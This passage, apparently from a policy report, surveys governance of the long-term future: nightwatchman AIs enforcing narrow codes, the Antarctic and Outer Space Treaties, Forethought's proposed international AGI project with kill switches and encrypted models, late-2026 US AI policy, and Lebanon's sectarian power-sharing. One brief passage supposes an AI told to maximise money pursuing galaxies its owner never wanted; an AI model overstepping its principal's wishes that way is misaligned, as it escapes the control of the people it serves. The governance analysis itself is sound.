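- It would enforce contracts with distant partners when both sides had asked it to, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods.

Residents could otherwise govern themselves as they wished, and legitimate authorities, such as a vote of everyone, could update the rules.

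Because prevention is local, the distances matter much less. But identical nightwatchmen would all have the same faults. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using one design everywhere carries a 1% risk of losing everything. With ten independent designs, total failure is almost impossible, but the chance that at least one design fails is nearly 10%. Using ten designs would therefore be worse than using one if a single rogue colony could destroy everyone else.

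Surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility, and some people would consider any future under such a system less free. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Nobody would then protect the victims of a cruel regime within a galaxy. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code, and nobody can give such guarantees today.

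Legal title to a galaxy may mean little unless someone can reliably enforce it. *On owning galaxies*, another online essay, doubts that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence.

### People who did not choose their community

Nardo deliberately designs the system to make leaving difficult. "Firewalls" would block information from the outer shells, so that people on Earth could find meaning in ordinary life and nobody more advanced could manipulate them. Nardo accepts that this is unfair to people who would have longer or happier lives elsewhere. As compensation, they could move outward when they died if they would have endorsed the move on reflection. Alternatively, a person could be copied while alive, with one copy staying and the other leaving. But people can't ask to go to a place they have never heard of, so someone else would have to decide what they would have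 wanted.

Nozick's proposal also has a problem with children, who never consented to their community's rules. He thought they must somehow learn what other communities are like, but recognized that their parents might have founded the community to keep such knowledge out. Compulsory education or an offer to leave at adulthood would help, but both would be imposed from outside, and the strictest communities would see them as attacks on their way of life.

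Created minds are harder to protect with a right to leave. Ramsahoye warns that a state could manufacture citizens whose values ensured that they never wanted to leave, even if they were free to. Protecting these minds would require limits on how people may design them, which would be much more intrusive than requiring open borders.

In part of Ramsahoye's article, Aaron Aggarwal says that a community can protect itself from a dominant outside culture by filtering information and closing its borders, but that the same measures trap its members and suppress dissent. Ramsahoye would allow targeted, non-violent intervention against regimes that lock people in. An authority with that power could also use it against merely unpopular communities.

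In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that mutual toleration had ended many religious wars, and that no dogma was likely to stay the same for more than a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. A third pointed out that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that others might do the same to prove their own loyalty. The historical record favors toleration, but it comes from a time when parents could not guarantee what their descendants would believe.

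### Atrocities and holy places

Borders do not help when one group considers what happens in another's territory an atrocity, as in the conflict over wild nature described earlier. When a commenter on *Stratified Utopia* raised a similar case, Nardo replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually want to reduce the total amount of it, so they care much more about distant galaxies than about Earth. They might accept wilderness on Earth in exchange for a ban on it elsewhere.

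That deal could satisfy nature lovers who care mainly about Earth, but not those who want wild planets in every galaxy. Nardo has no good answer for someone who cares only that no suffering exists on Earth, but he or she believes this view is rare. Nobody has measured how rare it is, or how many people would find others' suffering intolerable wherever it occurred.

A universal ban on extreme cruelty would help with cases that nearly everyone condemns. If each of the Milky Way's hundred billion or more star systems had only a one-in-a-million chance of adopting some monstrous practice, over 100,000 would do so. But the groups would first have to define cruelty. *AI 2040* bans torture and relies partly on advanced AI to work out what counts, including which experiences are bad for the beings that have them. The definition can decide a dispute that the borders were meant to avoid. If it covered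 animals eaten alive by predators, it would forbid the nature lovers' galaxies, and if it did not, their opponents would have to tolerate those galaxies.

Holy places cause a different difficulty, because two groups may want the same site. Attachment to Jerusalem or Mecca does make Nardo's division easier in one respect, since believers have little reason to compete for a distant galaxy that can't replace either city. But Nardo gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Groups that want to pray at the same site can use it at different times, but they can't take turns if one group wants a building where the other's already stands, and no amount of wealth would create a second original site.

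### Racing and unlimited demands

If galaxies belong to whoever reaches them first, every group has reason to launch early and travel as fast as possible. Forethought warns that groups in such a race might use up much of the energy of the stars they pass to make their next probes faster. Groups with "locust" values, who care more about acquiring resources than using them well, could then spread the farthest.

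Agreeing on shares before the first launch would remove much of this incentive, if someone could enforce the agreement. Forethought would also delay expansion until people had settled on the nightwatchmen's rules, but a group that expanded early might gain an irreversible lead. *Space governance*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that long delays can require more international agreement than is feasible. It suggests working out in advance how to allocate property and restrict weapons in space. A group that accepts a border may still be waiting for a chance to cross it. Ramsahoye thinks expansionist cultures might settle for limited territory because something is better than nothing, but acknowledges that they could be lying.

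Borders also do little for groups with linear values that want every galaxy for different purposes, and altruists may have many such rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. By that guess, if one person in a thousand were an altruist, 99% of people with linear preferences would still want galaxies for other reasons. The altruists might also disagree among themselves.

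Nardo considers ways mundane values could also become unlimited. An AI told to make as much money as possible might pursue distant galaxies that its owner never wanted. People who care about status might try to own more stars than their neighbors. Nardo replies that people show off with expensive possessions rather than heavy ones, so a house on Earth might confer more status than a remote galaxy. Competing for rank also wastes resources without raising the average rank, which gives the competitors a reason to agree to stop. Nardo accepts that an uncoordinated market might not produce that agreement.

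### The Antarctic and Outer Space Treaties

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 covers territory that nobody has settled permanently. Seven states had already claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. Article IV lets states keep their claims without requiring others to recognize them, bans new claims, and provides that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken an existing claim. Building a research station therefore no longer helps to establish ownership, which removes one motive for states to race to occupy the continent. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets the states that run it inspect one another's stations.

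The Antarctic Treaty is still in force in 2026. Antarctica has had no war and no new recognized claims, and the arrangement held even when Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. A protocol signed in 1991 bans mining. But all seven claims survive, so the treaty has only postponed the question of ownership. Decisions require consensus, and China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves under a related convention. Antarctica has been an easy test in one respect, because extracting minerals there would be very expensive.

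Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars "national appropriation" of space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation, or any other means. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It remains in force in 2026, and no government has annexed the Moon or a planet.

The Outer Space Treaty has not prevented a dispute over resources. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that the treaty's wording leaves unclear whether private companies may appropriate parts of space, and whether anyone may own material removed from it. Until recently, the usual interpretation was that the treaty forbade both, since private property depends on a state to guarantee it. But The Guardian (2025) reported that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan had adopted licensing systems for space resources, while Russia and China defended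 space as common property. Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, argue that international acceptance of space as a commons is declining, which makes the idea less useful as a basis for new rules.

The dispute over space resources began before anyone had a viable business selling materials brought back from space. Some people have proposed a consent-based regime for space, modeled on Antarctica's, that would allow only uses needed for survival, such as extracting water. If AI made mining and manufacturing in space cheap, this regime would face much stronger pressure than Antarctica's has. Banning territorial claims would not be enough, because a company allowed to keep whatever it extracts can consume an entire asteroid without claiming to own it.

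## Proposals for joint and temporary government during the AI transition

Several writers propose that groups agree now on how to govern during the transition to advanced AI, but postpone the final division of the long-term future until they better understand the technology and their own values. The Antarctic Treaty postponed a territorial dispute in a similar way.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society is on track for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He argues for waiting to choose an ideal society because many past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look dreadful now, and he expects later generations to think the same of any designed today. He also rejects "protopianism", the policy of fixing the most urgent problems one at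 a time, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and someone would have to decide which came first.

A viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organize public debate so that better arguments win over time. MacAskill and Ord earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity would debate the good life. MacAskill now treats this as one possible viatopia and thinks AI could make the reflection quite short.

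His exact definition of a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", which lies at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of an empty universe would qualify, but one guaranteed a future worth 10% as much as that outcome would not.

Groups with opposed values may find this standard hard to meet. Suppose three groups want entirely different things, their values are linear in resources, and each group's best feasible outcome is to get everything. Whether they share equally or draw lots, each expects a third of its best outcome, so none would call the result a viatopia. If their values grew with the square root of resources, an equal split would give each group 58% of its best outcome, and all three would call it a viatopia.

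Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had earlier listed what people with many different aims should want from AI policy. Their list covers safe and rapid technical progress, how the gains are allocated, how digital minds are treated, and how well decisions are made. They wanted everyone to benefit, and wanted to prevent wealth and power from becoming far more concentrated than existing social agreements allow. Like MacAskill in his essay, they describe good conditions but don't say who should provide them.

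### An international AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific about who would govern. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the reason for involving several governments. It argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm its rivals. Its board would decide what the AI systems obeyed, and company boards were not designed for that kind of power. Forethought holds these views tentatively. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of this work as unfinished research that Forethought does not plan to continue.

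The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out would make Chinese membership more likely. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

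| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | In proportion to equity |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. The other members would have no power over these decisions on the Banzhaf index described earlier. Major decisions, including which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The US would therefore need the support of at least five of the eight other founders, and any four of them could block a decision.

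The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this second test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies can buy equity but can't vote. If they bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points reserved for later investors, and only countries' shares counted as votes, the US would have two-thirds of the votes by itself.

Physical checks would support the legal ones. Half the project's data centers would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These checks could stop the US from seizing the project, but they would not let the other founders run it. The kill switches are also hard to design, because New Zealand could threaten to shut everything down if each founder could act alone, and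 the US could prevent a shutdown if all had to agree.

Non-member countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the profits, cheap access to AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought fixes the voting shares so that no country can gain votes by mass-producing citizens, whether digital or biological. It admits that the shares could eventually bear little relation to population. It defends the narrow membership by arguing that moral diversity grows far more when representation expands from one ruler to a hundred million people than from there to all eight billion. But representing more people does not necessarily add moral views, and the seats belong to states. People who care about wild-animal suffering, for example, are a small minority in all nine founding countries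 and would probably have no delegate. Lijphart's model, by contrast, gives seats to the rival groups themselves.

### The clause requiring new terms

The founding treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought proposes this limit because it expects people to design a better government after more thought and with AI's help.

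A sunset clause would end the project's authority on that date unless the members renewed it. Forethought's clause is weaker, because the draft does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline. Whatever happened then would be the disagreement point in the new negotiations. If the old terms continued, the US could reject any offer that gave it less than it already had. If the project dissolved, half of its data centers would still be on American soil, and the US might again do better than its partners without a deal. The deadline would protect the weaker members only if the strongest one had something to lose by missing it. For example, the models could stay encrypted until two-thirds of the founders had accepted new terms. This would require the US to agree at the start and everyone to be prevented from making a secret copy.

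### Intelsat

The project borrows its structure from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, the United States had the technology and money to build one alone. It took on partners mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries.

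The US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. They based voting shares on expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. The US got 60.1%, helped by a rule that counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. New members could dilute its share, but never below 50.5%, so it could always veto a proposal.

On fourteen kinds of important decision, the US also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant persuading at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

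The US got these favorable terms by promising to renegotiate them, and it kept that promise. Talks began in 1969 and produced a new agreement that took effect in 1973. The agreement ended the US majority by capping its share at 40%, however much the US used the system, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. It also took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run Intelsat from the start, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

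Intelsat's experience is encouraging for temporary arrangements, but the US had expected its technological lead to shrink, and it tried to prolong the interim terms while the lead lasted. Its partners could trust the promise to renegotiate because they would be in a stronger position by then. A country leading in AI might instead expect to grow stronger. This would create a commitment problem that Intelsat never faced, because the country's partners would have less reason to trust that it would keep such a promise.

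AGI would also matter far more to armed forces than satellite communications did. Private companies own almost all the advanced chips, whereas governments developed much of the early satellite technology. The US also depends more on its allies now, especially for Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, which gives the allies more leverage but could slow negotiations. A country that got a bad deal from Intelsat still had its own army and economy to fall back on, but a country that got a bad deal from a joint AGI project might not.

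### A convention at the threshold

Forethought separately proposes a global convention, with the main negotiations taking place just before AI progress became explosive. The US would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month once progress crossed a defined threshold. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks and economic indicators, would decide when that had happened. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The convention would draft treaties, though the US would probably still have the final say. The treaties would cover AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

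The threshold is meant to come before any country is far ahead, while a threat to withhold chipmaking equipment still carries weight, so that everyone keeps some bargaining power. It should also come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for delegates to use capable AI advisers. A reader of the proposal pointed out that a benchmark could trigger the convention when no intelligence explosion was coming, or that governments could wait for a signal that never came while gradual dangers built up.

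A month is very short, given that Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on a new text about satellites. Forethought replies that governments could do much of the drafting beforehand and extend the convention if necessary. Enforcement is a harder problem, because the US might soon be strong enough to ignore any treaties it had signed. Forethought suggests that the US might comply anyway, or that the treaties could require all further AI development to take place in an international project. In the second case, the convention would depend on the kill switches and encrypted models described above.

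### Who holds power in late 2026

Private companies still build the leading AI systems, and the US government supervises them mostly informally. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized it as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

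The government also has a framework for reviewing new models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. According to Conner's October analysis, the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allies could help make the chips and still have no access to the most capable systems. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the executive order on AI relies on broad presidential discretion and bypasses the usual rulemaking and accountability.

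China's government is the other power that a global settlement would need. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the US to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. These two aims may conflict, because a country has less reason to cooperate with a rival that is trying to keep it behind. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is far short of joint government.

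*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules to pace the whole frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

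These are constraining institutions, as defined earlier, because they would limit what the companies may do without giving anyone else a part in making decisions, apart from a powerful new veto for the government. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply with the rules and small ones could not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that a company winning the race should not set the pace. Congress had passed no such law by early December, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January.

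The companies also influence the balance of power through the principles they train into their models. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. However, Anthropic can revise the document. Forethought's draft treaty would make the choice of such principles a major decision for the member states. It also suggests barring any AI loyal to a single country or person.

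People also disagree about whether one project should have a monopoly. Forethought wants one, at least for a short time, so that the developer can slow down without being overtaken. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but it also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. This would spread the profits more widely, but shareholder votes would go mainly to people who already have money.

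### Why a leader would share

A leader's selfish reason to share comes mainly from the chance that it would fail alone. Suppose other countries have a 30% chance of stopping its solo project through sabotage, a chip embargo or war, which would leave it with nothing. If the leader values resources linearly, it should accept any secure share above 70%. If the value it places on resources grows with their square root, it should accept any secure share above 49%.

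The threats Forethought lists include withholding chipmaking machines, selling them to China instead, closing markets to American AI, and attacking data centers. Forethought concedes that many of these seem unlikely today, but expects countries to behave differently if they think they are about to lose all their power. The US would also gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips under the plan. It would keep control of most decisions, which makes the plan easier for it to accept but means that it would share little power.

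Most of the threats also weaken over time. The Netherlands can refuse to supply machines for the next generation of chips, but the US would still have the chips it already owns. Partners would therefore need to secure the kill switches and their part of the encrypted models early, while the US still needed their cooperation.

Companies have a different reason to accept common rules. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. A shared speed limit could preserve each company's position relative to its rivals, so the leading company might welcome it. The leader would give up much more by letting a rival vote on what the AI values, which the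 employees didn't ask for.

### Entrenchment and delay

A temporary government might refuse to give up power. Such governments can end on schedule, as South Africa's compulsory coalition did, but one with superintelligent AI would no longer depend on officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders. Forethought replies that several democracies would watch one another, and that few democratic leaders want to be dictators. But the project might last for many years, and its members could agree to keep power from everyone else. Forethought's plan offers outsiders only money and promises, which would not give them the power over the project that they would need to prevent this.

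Even if a temporary government gave up power on schedule, its leading member could use the interim to get ahead. Suppose that member starts with as many resources as the other members combined. If its resources double every year and theirs double every two years, it will hold 85% of the total after five years and bargain from that position. A treaty could copy the Antarctic Treaty's rule that nothing done in the meantime strengthens a claim. It could also ban settling space until the final agreement, and Forethought hopes its convention would delay such moments of lock-in. But freezing legal claims would not reduce the advantage of a larger army or data center. The members would also have to limit how far one of them could outgrow the rest, and the leader would be the least willing to accept that.

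Delay also harms some groups more than others. A few years matter greatly to people who are ill now and hardly at all to someone who cares about distant galaxies. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A transitional government could reduce this harm by allowing medical uses of AI early and postponing only the decisions that would be hard to reverse.

### Whether rules for reflection can be neutral

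Viatopia requires people to keep options open and let better arguments win. Someone who believes that God has already revealed the truth has little to gain from this process, and his children might lose their faith because of it. An ascetic might see material abundance as a temptation. And if the transitional government left wild nature alone until the debate ended, it would favor nature lovers over animal welfarists, who would see each year of waiting as another year of suffering for wild animals.

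MacAskill intends viatopia to suit many moral views, including those that judge actions by more than their consequences, and he calls his list of conditions provisional. He also warns that without a plan, markets and geopolitics would shape the future by default. That default would also be biased, because it favors the values of people with money and weapons. A religious believer could therefore accept a process he considers biased if he expected to do even worse in a race for control, though a group that expects to win the race would not have this reason. The believer would have more reason to accept the process if its rules let his community keep its own schools and forms of worship regardless of what the wider debate concluded.

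One reader of MacAskill's essay doubted that humanity could hold this discussion, because most people are unwilling or unable to take part and even thoughtful people agree on very little. Another reader suggested that society should treat every arrangement as provisional, even eons from now. This would protect people from permanent mistakes, but those who want a world bound forever to one faith or law could never have one. They would have as much reason to resist this proposal as any other final settlement.

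## Lebanon: fixed shares, outside patrons and paralysis

Lebanon's power-sharing began as a temporary measure. The 1926 constitution, adopted under French rule, gave religious communities fair shares of public jobs and cabinet posts but set no date for ending the arrangement. A century later, Lebanon still allocates power by sect, and it has fought a fifteen-year civil war partly over how large each sect's share should be.

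### The National Pact and the 1932 census

When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its Maronite Christian president and Sunni Muslim prime minister made an unwritten agreement, the National Pact. The president would always be a Maronite and the prime minister a Sunni, and custom soon reserved the post of speaker of parliament for a Shiite. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio every parliament kept until the civil war. Christians would also stop looking to France for protection, and Muslims would stop seeking union with Syria or a larger Arab state.

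The ratio rested on a 1932 census that found a slight Christian majority. Lebanon has not held an official census since. Abdel-Fattah (2010), in *The Comparative Effect of Minority Vetoes on Shared Governance*, explains that politicians avoided a new count because they feared for the country's stability and because Christians would have had to give up their advantage. Muslims had meanwhile become the majority, which Abdel-Fattah attributes to Christian emigration and the arrival of Palestinian refugees. But few of the refugees became citizens, so higher Muslim birth rates probably did more to change the electorate.

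Estimates now commonly put Christians at about a third of the population. If that is right, the 6:5 ratio would give each Christian 2.4 times as much representation as each Muslim, and even equal shares give each Christian twice as much.

The pact had no rule for revising the shares. A formula that adjusted them after every census could have solved this, but Christians expected their share of the population to shrink and had enough seats to block it. Sunni leaders may also have been reluctant to hold a census, since Shiites were growing faster than Sunnis and might then have claimed the premiership.

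### The 1958 crisis and the civil war

The first serious breakdown came in 1958. President Camille Chamoun had sided with the West against Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, whom many Lebanese Muslims admired. Chamoun's opponents also suspected him of planning to stay for a second term, which the constitution forbade. An armed revolt began in May, and in July about 14,000 American troops landed at Chamoun's request. The crisis ended after parliament elected the army commander, Fuad Chehab, who had kept his soldiers out of the fighting. Chehab gave Muslims more public jobs but did not change the 6:5 ratio.

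The next crisis concerned Palestinian fighters attacking Israel from southern Lebanon. Most Muslim leaders wanted to let them operate, and most Christian leaders wanted the army to stop them. In 1969 the dispute left the country without a functioning cabinet for seven months, until an agreement in Cairo allowed the fighters to stay. Civil war broke out in 1975 between Christian militias and the Palestinians, whose Lebanese allies wanted to abolish sectarian shares. In 1976 the army split along sectarian lines and Syria sent in troops. Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982, and perhaps 150,000 people had died by 1990.

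Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the constitution. The pact had worked for three decades, and both breakdowns coincided with regional upheavals. The course of the war also suggests that the fixed shares were not its only cause. In February 1976 the president, with Syrian backing, proposed equal numbers of Christian and Muslim seats. The main opposition alliance refused because the plan kept sectarian allocation, and the war continued for another fourteen years before ending on similar terms. By then most militias had foreign sponsors and little reason to trust one another's promises.

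That doesn't show that equal seats in 1970 would have failed, because a year of fighting had hardened everyone's demands. Power-sharing also made the state less able to deal with armed outsiders, as the seven months without a cabinet showed. Lijphart thought that an external threat helps rival groups cooperate, but it does so only if they all feel threatened. In Lebanon, nearly every foreign force that frightened one community looked like a protector to another. The two causes most likely reinforced each other, with disputed shares giving the communities a reason to seek foreign allies, who then supplied the means to fight.

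### The Taif Agreement

In 1989, surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in the Saudi city of Taif and negotiated new terms. The agreement, available in English in UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024), made the shares equal and moved power from the president to the cabinet.

| | Before the war | After Taif |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and Muslim seats | 54 and 45 | 54 and 54 |
| Executive power | President | Cabinet |
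| Choice of prime minister | President | President, after consultations with deputies that bind him |
| President's role in cabinet | Appoints and dismisses ministers | May chair meetings but has no vote |
| Major decisions | No special majority | Two-thirds of ministers |

Parliament grew from 99 seats to 108, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord*, so Muslims could gain nine seats without any Christian losing one. It now has 128, still divided equally between Christians and Muslims. Only one person can be president, so negotiators couldn't expand that office in the same way. They left it to the Maronites and reduced its powers.

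Equal shares were also supposed to be temporary. The agreement calls the abolition of political sectarianism "a fundamental national objective" and provides for a national council, under the president, to propose a phased plan for it. Once voters had elected a parliament without sectarian seats, a new senate would represent the religious communities on crucial issues only. The agreement gave militias six months to hand over their weapons but set no deadline for ending sectarian allocation. A parliament whose members all held sectarian seats was responsible for starting the process. Lebanon's leaders never carried out the plan, and the shares continued because the agreement had no sunset clause.

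Syria was the outside guarantor, but hardly a neutral one. Under the Taif agreement, Syrian troops were to spend up to two years helping the government regain control of the country, then pull back toward the Bekaa valley in the east. They stayed until 2005, when mass protests followed the murder of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister. In the meantime Syria settled quarrels among Lebanese politicians and largely decided who became president. It also let Hezbollah, a Shiite party and militia backed by Iran, keep its weapons to fight Israel's occupation of the south while most other militias disarmed.

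Lebanon has had three long presidential vacancies since Taif, all of which began after Syrian troops left in 2005. The constitution had not changed, which suggests that Syrian pressure had kept politicians from using vetoes they already had. In *Consociationalism in Mid-Life Crisis?*, Nesr (2025) contrasts Lebanon with Bosnia, where foreign supervision is formal, and argues that Lebanese groups that feel threatened turn to foreign patrons when they might otherwise have compromised at home. This fits the period after 2005 well, but before then Syria, the most influential patron, had an army in the country.

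### The blocking third

Under Taif, ministers who make up more than a third of the cabinet can block any major decision, including those on war and peace, the budget, senior appointments and the election law. They can also bring down the government by resigning, because a cabinet falls if it loses more than a third of its members. The Lebanese call this number of seats a blocking third.

Hezbollah and its allies demanded a blocking third in 2006. The Saudi-backed government refused, according to PA-X, a database of peace agreements. A long standoff followed. In May 2008 the cabinet banned Hezbollah's private communications network, and Hezbollah fighters took control of West Beirut. Democracy Now!'s *Lebanese Cabinet, Hezbollah Reach Unity Deal* (2008) reported that the clashes killed at least 67 people. The cabinet withdrew the ban, and the rival leaders went to Qatar to negotiate.

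The *Doha Agreement ‘On the Results of the Lebanese National Dialogue Conference’* (PA-X, 2008) gave the majority 16 ministers, the opposition 11 and the president 3. The most important decisions needed 20 of the 30 votes (AsiaNews, 2008). The opposition's eleventh seat let it block them, because with only ten ministers opposed, the other twenty could still have passed a proposal. The extra seat also meant that if the opposition resigned, the cabinet would lose more than a third of its members rather than exactly a third.

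The parties at Doha also promised not to resign from the government or obstruct it, and to stop using weapons for political gain. Hezbollah had just used its weapons to win the seats it had been demanding for eighteen months. In the next cabinet the opposition officially had only ten of the thirty seats, but in January 2011 its ten ministers and one of the president's resigned in protest against the international tribunal investigating Hariri's murder, and the government fell.

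A party that names every minister from one sect can have a second veto, because the Taif Agreement declares that any authority that violates the principle of coexistence is illegitimate. When all five Shiite ministers resigned in 2006, too few ministers had left to bring down the cabinet, but the opposition argued that a government without Shiites had lost its right to govern. This helps explain why parties fight so hard over a single ministerial post.

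By established practice, two-thirds of parliament's 128 deputies must be present to elect a president, so 43 can block the vote by staying away. Boycotts by Hezbollah and its allies left the presidency empty for 29 months from May 2014, until parliament elected Michel Aoun, the candidate Hezbollah wanted. After his term ended in October 2022, the post was vacant again for more than two years. Twelve attempts to choose a successor failed, according to L'Orient Today's *Army Chief Joseph Aoun elected 14th president of Lebanon* (2025).

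The second vacancy also prevented Lebanon from forming a proper government. The cabinet had automatically lost office when a new parliament began its term in May 2022, and its replacement needed the president's signature. A caretaker cabinet with narrow powers therefore had to manage a financial collapse that had begun in 2019.

### Vetoes over jobs and reforms

Some vetoes have protected jobs and influence more clearly than any community's vital interests. In 2020, after an explosion in Beirut's port killed more than 200 people, France pressed for a government of specialists to carry out reforms and secure foreign aid. The prime minister-designate, Mustapha Adib, gave up within a month because Hezbollah and its Shiite ally Amal insisted on controlling the finance ministry. The two parties argue that because many decrees require the finance minister's signature, holding the post gives Shiites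 a say alongside the Maronite president and the Sunni prime minister. The ministry also controls a great deal of money. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the parties made the same demand in 2025 and also wanted to name all the Shiite ministers and keep their preferred acting governor at the central bank.

Christian politicians have used vetoes in similar ways. The Taif Agreement splits only the most senior public jobs equally between Christians and Muslims, and the rest are meant to be filled on ability. Yet in the late 2010s President Michel Aoun's camp held up the appointment of more than a hundred forest guards who had passed the civil service exam, because too few were Christians.

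Vetoes can also obstruct the courts. In October 2021 Hezbollah and Amal demanded the removal of the judge investigating the port explosion, who had pursued former ministers allied with them. The two parties' ministers boycotted the cabinet, which did not meet for three months.

Electoral reform is especially difficult because the politicians who must approve it owe their seats to the existing law. The Taif Agreement called for elections in governorates, large districts where candidates would often need votes from several communities. The Doha Agreement brought back the smaller districts of a 1960 law, many of them dominated by one sect, and referred an expert commission's reforms to parliament. Parliament adopted some of them but rejected proportional representation and official printed ballots. Parties therefore kept printing their own ballots and could vary the layout to check whether families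 they had helped had voted for them. Parliament introduced both reforms in 2017, after the main leaders agreed on district boundaries that suited them.

### Defenders and critics

The system's defenders see sectarian representation as a kind of federalism for people who live side by side. *On the Development of the Concept of Consociational Democracy* (Bishara, 2018) quotes the writer Michel Chiha, who in 1947 compared Lebanon's religious communities to Swiss cantons. The legal scholar Antoine Messarra develops the comparison, arguing that each community has self-rule without a territory of its own because it governs matters such as marriage and inheritance for its members wherever they live. He accepts that rigid quotas undermine equal opportunity and weaken the administration, but regards politicians' exploitation of religion as a separate problem that abolishing the quotas would not solve.

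This kind of autonomy could suit moral communities that share territory, but it makes leaving one's community difficult. Lebanon has no general civil marriage, so couples who don't want a religious wedding often marry in Cyprus. Bishara, a critic of the system, doubts that family law sustains it, because if it did, secular marriage and inheritance laws would be enough to end political sectarianism. He thinks power-sharing can turn into a cartel of communal leaders, and prefers equal citizenship with some local and cultural autonomy.

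Another argument for fixed shares is that they make a community's size matter less. Christians have less to fear from emigration if they keep half the seats regardless, and no community gains seats by growing. But Lebanon shows that a community's fixed share can end up far from its share of the population.

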